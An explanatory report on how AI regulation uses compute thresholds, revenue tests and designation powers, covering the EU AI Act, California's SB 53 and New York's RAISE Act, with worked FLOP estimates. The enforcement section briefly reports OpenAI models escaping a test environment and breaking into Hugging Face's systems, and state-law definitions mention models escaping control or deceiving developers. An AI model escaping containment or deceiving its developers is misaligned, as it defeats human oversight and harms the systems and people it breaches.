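# When AI regulation's thresholds miss the risk: compute limits, systemic-risk designations and lessons from critical infrastructure

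## How rules decide who is covered: thresholds, lists and designations

The strictest duties in AI regulation, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft, apply only when a model or its developer meets a formal criterion. The most common criterion is the amount of computation used to train the model. Banking, chemical-safety and infrastructure laws have used similar criteria for decades, such as the size of a bank's assets or the quantity of a chemical stored at a site. These criteria are quick to apply, but none of them measures danger directly, so a dangerous model or company can fall outside rules meant to contain that kind of danger.

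Regulators draw such lines mainly because they cannot inspect everyone. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most advanced models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its unit for evaluating frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Its caseload is also hard to predict. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, projected that hundreds of models might pass the Act's main threshold by 2026, with an error range of 25 to about 2,000. It recommended using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold set that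 way depends on how many models an office can examine properly, which may have little to do with the point at which models become dangerous.

Compliance also costs money. A company that spends heavily on training a model can usually afford to evaluate it, but a university group might give up its project because of the expense. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore describe a compute threshold as an initial filter that spares most developers the cost of compliance and the regulator the cost of checking them.

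### Four tests

A threshold is a number at or above which duties apply. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. Companies can work out for themselves whether they meet a threshold, and there is little to dispute in court.

Lawmakers can also list what a rule covers. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring and education, and the rules for those uses will apply from December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The size of the model doesn't affect whether a use is covered. A list is weak because it covers only what its drafters thought of.

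To designate an organisation, model or site, officials apply criteria to that particular case and decide that it falls under stricter rules. The AI Act allows this for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, as long as its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. Designation lets officials look at the actual model, but every case takes staff time, and somebody has to notice the model first.

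Under self-declaration, the organisation takes the first step by reporting that it meets the test. A developer whose general-purpose model has passed the AI Act's compute threshold, or will pass it, must tell the Commission within two weeks. Tests that look purely numerical often depend on self-declaration in this way. Outsiders can roughly count a platform's users, but they seldom know how much computation a company used, and few developers publish the figure. Erben and colleagues suggest checks such as protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They doubt that regulators could find every undeclared training run without new legal powers or international agreements.

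### Proxies and the two kinds of error

All four tests rely to some degree on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a risk the rule cannot measure directly. Training compute serves as a proxy because more computation reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, and fewer errors tend to bring more practical abilities, though individual abilities can appear suddenly and are hard to forecast. More able models can in turn do more harm if they are misused or malfunction. Each step loses some accuracy, and capabilities are themselves only a rough guide to risk, so compute is "a very imperfect proxy", in the words of *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

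Regulators accept compute as a proxy because the better proxies can't be measured early enough. Testers need a trained model before they can measure its capabilities, and nobody can count users before release, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The size of the developer is also easy to check, but an expert group convened by California's governor cautioned that tests such as employee headcount could overlook important companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group thought compute might be the most attractive option.

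A proxy can miss dangerous cases (false negatives) or cover harmless ones (false positives, or over-inclusion). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery tool, as an example of a miss. When researchers reversed its goal so that it searched for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Erben and colleagues think the AI Act's threshold is already over-inclusive because it covers models of earlier generations, which probably pose no systemic risk.

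Whether a threshold misses the risk depends on the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* objects that systems that need little compute have long done serious harm in policing, welfare and employment, and that a focus on compute draws attention away from them. Heim and Koessler would agree that compute is the wrong test for those systems. In their view, such harm comes largely from how people use a model, so rules about uses, like the AI Act's list, should address it, and most AI rules should not depend on compute. That answers the objection only where rules about uses exist and someone enforces them.

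Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Lowering a training-compute threshold brings more models under the rules. Any dangerous models it adds are no longer missed, but any harmless ones are covered unnecessarily. No threshold can avoid both errors unless every dangerous model uses more training compute than every harmless one, and compute is too rough a proxy for danger to separate them that cleanly.

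Lowering a compute threshold quickly increases the number of models it covers. In July 2024, when Heim and Koessler were writing, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and perhaps a handful of models had passed 10^25. By the time *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared, more than 200 had passed 10^23, up from two in 2017. The Commission had to choose a threshold when it decided which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10^22 and then raised it to 10^23. The Commission also allowed exceptions, so a narrow model above the threshold can be excluded and a versatile one below it can still count.

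Choosing a compute threshold is harder because a fixed one can become less accurate over time in two ways. First, it can miss models as capable as those it was set to cover. According to estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, after three years developers could match a model that took 10^25 operations with about a sixteenth of the computation, which would put the new model below a 10^25 threshold. Second, the computation used in training runs has been growing four- to five-fold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more unremarkable models. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that any threshold will become obsolete but argues that the law still needs one, and that lawmakers should therefore make it easy to update.

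Heim and Koessler propose that a crude threshold should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model, and that the evaluation results should determine which heavier duties apply. This makes over-inclusion much less burdensome, but it doesn't help catch risky models below the threshold, because nobody has to evaluate them.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

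Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are a total and not a speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak rate, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips a week at that rate.

A developer can add up the use of its chips, or it can estimate the total from the design of the model. The second method needs two figures: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that a model learns in training, and the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction. This costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through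 the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but these seldom matter much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent.

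DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful case because the company published the necessary figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, but its design is a "mixture of experts": it contains many subnetworks, and only a few of them process any given token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

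C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This amount of compute is about 33 times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. It is about a third of the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of 10^26, the usual figure in American rules.

The result depends heavily on which parameters N counts. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. N should include only the active parameters, since the others aren't used to process a given token, but a rule that didn't specify this would invite disputes about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

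DeepSeek's chip records allow a rough check of the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The main training phase took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, much of it in a low-precision number format in which such chips can reach about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed throughout, they would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so the estimate implies that they achieved about 17 percent of their peak. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as typical. The 17 percent figure is slightly below that range but believable, because part of the run used slower formats.

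DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. The company put the chip cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. These facts weaken two arguments for compute thresholds: that compute shows which models are at the frontier, and that only very rich companies can get near the threshold. Neither fact makes the model dangerous, so it is not a miss in the sense used here.

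People also disagree about which computation to count. After pre-training, the main phase, developers improve a model with smaller amounts of training, called post-training, which can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. The AI Act's recitals include post-training in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out, partly because it usually came to around 1 percent of pre-training compute. The share was small for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released a month later, the share was already about 20 percent, according to Erben and colleagues. At that size, it is harder to justify excluding post-training as too small to matter.

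### Designating critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems and services whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health and safety, such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. When a government designates an operator as critical, the operator usually has to meet security standards and report serious incidents. The decision depends on who relies on the operator. Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, national authorities consider how many people use a service, how far other sectors rely on it and whether customers could get it elsewhere. A water company with old pumps can qualify because a city has no other supply. Compute thresholds concern what a model may be able to do, so a model can pass one before it has any users. However, the number of users is one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates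 a model under the AI Act, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training compute to catch the most widely used models as well as the most capable.

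## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold and a power to designate below it

The AI Act uses both a compute threshold and a power of designation to choose which general-purpose models get the strictest oversight. Models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to qualify, though their developers can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. By December 2026, at least 33 models had probably passed the threshold, but there was no public record that the Commission had ever designated one below it.

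### Two routes into the strictest tier

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models with each other and doesn't mention any particular dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws or helping to make a weapon.

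Article 51 then adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This mainly determines who has the burden of proof. A model that took less compute but matches the most advanced ones also legally has high-impact capabilities, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must still notify the Commission. But the provider has little to measure its model against, because the text in force in July 2026 still contained no benchmark or score.

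Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition or it becomes clear that it will, so the period can begin before training does. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know a model will meet the condition one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts, because they plan such an expensive run in advance. A notification at that point gives the AI Office early warning but little information about risk, because there is no trained model to examine yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a second report after training and a third when the model is final.

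A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification. It must show that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the tier. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Showing that the model has few users would therefore probably not be enough.

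The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It then applies the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute used for training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission may also infer the amount of compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The other criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page.

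A small but very capable model would not stand out on the first few criteria, so a designation would have to be based on tests of its abilities or on its reach. The power also covers only general-purpose models, which excludes specialised ones such as ESM3, a model for designing proteins.

From six months after a model is designated, its provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model that its provider failed to report. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers in the main law.

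Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists four more duties for systemic-risk models: notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing systemic risks (including by evaluating the model), reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Most of the companies concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them. Signing it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance; only official technical standards could do that. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

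### Deciding what to count

Whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP can depend on what its developer counts. Recital 111 includes all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, even the generation of synthetic data (training material written by AI). Erben and colleagues propose a rule intended to still work when training methods change. Under this rule, a step counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

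They apply the rule to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search through continuations and only about 10^11 to learn from the result. The rule counts the search because the positions the search produced were of little use for training any other program. A developer that counted only the learning would report about 1/540 of the total.

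By contrast, the proposed rule would leave out the compute used to produce synthetic data that other developers could reuse. To train Tülu 405B, for example, the research institute AllenAI had a pool of other models answer a set of prompts and another capable model grade the answers. Erben and colleagues classify this material as largely reusable. Leaving it out is hard to reconcile with the recital, which names synthetic data generation as something to count. It would also give developers a reason to move computation from training to data preparation. Erben and colleagues concede more generally that any definition creates an incentive to find designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

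For the total, Erben and colleagues want providers to make one estimate from their chip records and another from the model's design, and then take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose a developer gets 1.2 × 10^25 from its chip records and 8.5 × 10^24 from the design. One figure is above the threshold and the other below it. The geometric mean is

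√(1.2 × 10^25 × 8.5 × 10^24) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP

so the model would be just inside the tier.

They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of steps that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless the AI Office asks for it. They argue that such steps are within the error of the estimates. This exemption looks risky given their own observation that post-training, at about 20 percent of the compute, improved the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 far more than that share would suggest. Post-training with slightly less compute might have had much the same effect without appearing in the detailed records.

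### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened because developers now get large gains in other ways. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computation after release, which the Act's compute total doesn't include. Developers also train new models on the output of other models, and the new model's total may leave out most of the compute used to train the older one.

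The study cites results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent. Researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on good synthetic data, using about 2 percent of its original training compute, and raised its score from 45 to 68 percent. A 125-million-parameter model reached 63 percent with similar methods. Models this small still seem unable to reason across many fields, and Erben and colleagues conclude that methods that use little compute work only on models with enough pre-training. If they are right, a compute threshold will remain better at finding broadly capable models than at finding small ones with a single dangerous skill.

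Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. They also suggest setting it by a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula would set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the figure Erben and colleagues recommend.

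Erben and colleagues favour raising the threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the AI Office has limited capacity and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. They accept that a higher threshold will miss some models, because the Commission can still designate those.

### The number of models above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. The newest models on its list date from about the middle of 2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

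Most of the 33 figures are rough. Epoch AI rates nine as high-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 was below it.

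Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform too well for their declared compute, but a regulator doing this would face the same problem. With errors of this size, it might catch a provider that declared a tenth of its real compute, but would probably miss one that left out a third to stay below 10^25.

Records from cloud companies would be more precise. Regulators could also require those companies to identify their largest customers, or keep a register of big computing clusters. But it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the AI Office demand such data, and cloud companies may resist to protect their clients' secrets.

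### The Commission's review

Governments and experts have been asking for a new threshold since at least 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one that year to ease the burden on their own companies. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, with training compute estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover either. Experts concerned about AI's risks also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers.

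In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. In May the EU's lawmakers amended other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's website describes the threshold as "currently under review".

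The February note also gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. That could be a problem if the Commission does raise the threshold, because the models below it would then be more capable and the Commission would have to rely more on designation, which depends on those criteria.

### Designation in practice

There is no public evidence that the Commission has designated a model below 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but neither a list nor any announcement of a designation appears to be on its websites. An unpublished decision is possible, because the Commission hasn't said that it has made no designations and the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Some compliance websites report designations, but only the Commission can make one, so these reports aren't proof without a decision from it.

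Designation under the AI Act is also easy to confuse with designation under the Digital Services Act. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the latter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That decision creates duties for the service people use, but it doesn't regulate how OpenAI builds or trains the underlying models.

The Commission had an early opportunity to use this power with DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading American models despite being trained with less compute than the threshold. In 2025 an official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons acknowledged that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The official added that the AI Office could designate models on the basis of capabilities, but there is no sign that it did so.

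The scientific panel can't have helped much at that stage. Its 60 experts first met only shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### The "moving target" objection

Delay alone can determine the outcome of such a case. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition without changing, because a competitor has released something better. Critics object that, because this standard moves, a model can leave the tier while the risk it poses stays the same. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers before the competitor's release can still do so afterwards.

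Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, 23 of those 25 would lose the presumption at once, leaving only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it. One of the 23 is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta might no longer have the tier's duties, but the downloaded copies would still be in use.

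A relative definition has some merit. As Erben and colleagues point out, a model may become less dangerous once other models help people defend against it, and the AI Office can't keep examining every old model. Limited staff is a reason to spend less time on an old model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Defences may also improve much faster against some dangers than against others.

The obvious remedy is to separate two questions that the Act treats as one: whether a model poses a systemic risk, and which models the AI Office should supervise most closely. The first would depend on the harm the model could do, regardless of how capable other models are. The second could still depend on compute and on how many models the office has time to supervise. An older model could then no longer be closely supervised, while its provider kept some duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

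Erben and colleagues partly agree, since they treat the threshold purely as a means of selecting models. They also say that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood, which is the main difficulty with the remedy. Someone would have to decide how much risk is too much, and that is harder than working out which models are the most advanced.

### Enforcement since August 2026

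The duties for systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's FAQ on its enforcement powers presents technical talks with providers as the preferred first step before using its formal powers.

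In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also had safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Act may cover even models that a company never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

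Reports of the AI Office's staffing differ because they count different groups. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is close to the 36 people The Next Web counted in the evaluation unit. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts there during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The resulting total of about 111 would still be below the minimum of 160 that Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, has recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

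If the 40 safety staff had to cover all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, there would be roughly one person for each. With the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, there would be two to four people per model, which is still few to check a provider's work on risks as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Pour Demain also issued an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, together with two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, including compute figures and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions to companies with evaluations and, where necessary,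 fines or removal from the market.

The complaint is strongest for compute. The Commission can now demand documents, and people who work with providers can report violations through its secure whistleblower tool. But the AI Office has to know which model to ask about. A provider that estimates its total training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not trigger the presumption and may never notify anyone, so the office would have to notice the model's performance or hear from an insider. Evaluation results are easier to verify because the office can demand access to a model it knows about and test it, if it has enough staff.

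## The United States: thresholds in state law and federal action without one

The usual American compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Three states use it in laws on frontier models and impose the heaviest duties only on developers that also have large revenues. The federal government has published no threshold, yet in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of another.

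### Where the American threshold came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI's Grok 3 became the first released model to pass the general threshold.

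State lawmakers adopted the 10^26 threshold, although Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for it. The threshold will soon cover more than a handful of models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Two tests in state law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, with the same definition of a frontier model as California's.

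These laws address catastrophic risk. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition.

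Both laws apply a compute test first. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. Only the compute the company itself uses counts, so a company that adapts somebody else's frontier model with little compute is probably not covered.

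The second test is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI also counts. A laboratory with no sales of its own is large if its affiliates' combined revenue exceeds the threshold.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change leaves a gap for distilled models, because neither state's definition mentions the compute used to train the larger model.

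The two laws now differ mainly in their deadlines, registration and penalties:

| Rule | Who it applies to | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers only | Yes | Yes |
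| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large developers only | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the state | Large developers only | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A safety framework describes how a company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects the model from theft. The company largely chooses what to promise, but the state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

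Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't. California does bar frontier developers of any size from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it lets those staff sue over retaliation.

New York is already preparing to enforce its law. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, and a separate state office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

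### A developer that passes only the compute test

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 250 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (250 × 10^9) × (60 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

which is just below the threshold. The company then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so this is a frontier model. The company had revenue of $120 million in 2026, has no affiliates and releases the model in March 2027.

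It must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, and it must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to say whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities, or what it would do if it found any. It also doesn't have to register in New York.

An alarming test result would not normally count as a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the start-up discovered before release that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither law would require it to tell the state.

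If the model succeeds and the company's revenue reaches $2 billion in 2027, the company would still not be a large developer that year, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The heavier duties would begin in January 2028, about nine months after the release.

### Advice from California's experts

The expert group that advised California's governor had studied how to choose such tests. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for its report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its headcount, for example), the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's properties (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its impact (such as its number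 of commercial users).

Their main advice is to choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should look at tests of that ability.

The best-fitting measure may not be usable in practice. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider when a company can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Companies can know a model's compute early, but outside checks also matter because a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. An earlier New York rule on AI had this problem.

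Like Heim and Koessler, the experts think compute may work best as a first filter. They are more sceptical of general tests of the developer's size, which could miss DeepSeek, or even OpenAI and Anthropic, while covering huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Lawmakers should be able to replace whichever measure they choose, as well as change its threshold.

SB 53 follows some of this advice. It applies a compute threshold first, so a supermarket chain with billions in revenue and a modest chatbot isn't covered. But revenue then determines which of the covered developers must disclose risk assessments. This spares small firms but is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes, since a model's dangerous abilities don't depend on its developer's sales. The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,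 may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### How California will review its definitions

Starting no later than 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely resemble the experts' list. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the Act's purposes.

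The department can only recommend changes in its report to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the thresholds, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. New York's office must likewise include any changes it recommends in annual reports, beginning in 2028.

The instructions for California's review may also be too narrow to fix the gap the legislature identified. They tell the department to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. If the department followed them closely, it would have little reason to propose heavier duties for a small company with a dangerous model.

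### The argument over revenue

The argument for a revenue test is that it spares companies that can't afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make this argument in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules for them. They point out that AI start-ups often spend heavily on training long before they earn much, so a threshold based on compute or training cost treats them like the large companies they are trying to compete with. Revenue shows that a company has customers and some money for lawyers and auditors.

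They also argue that revenue is easier to attribute to a company than training cost. One of their examples is a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning written by its own R1 model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, that producing the reasoning probably cost millions, and that all the research behind both companies' models cost closer to $1 billion. A law based on training cost would have to specify which figure counts. This is a good argument against cost thresholds, and part of it also applies to compute thresholds.

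The affordability argument is weaker when a law already has a compute threshold as high as 10^26 operations. At DeepSeek-V3's reported chip cost per operation, the start-up in the example would have spent about $190 million on its model, well over its annual revenue. A company that can raise that much from investors can probably also pay a few people to write a safety framework and summarise its tests. Investors might be less willing to fund repeated outside audits, but SB 53 doesn't require them.

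Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Someone can misuse a model on the day of its release, before the developer has earned anything from it, and a company that gives its model away may never earn much. Appenzeller and Perault mention with some approval a Texas proposal for a $100 billion threshold, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

The $500 million test probably matters little today, because few companies can afford a run above 10^26 and still have revenue below that figure. There will be more such companies if training gets cheaper and the number of models above the threshold grows as Epoch AI expects. The states could then spare small firms some of the paperwork and still require them to report dangerous test results.

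### Federal action in June 2026

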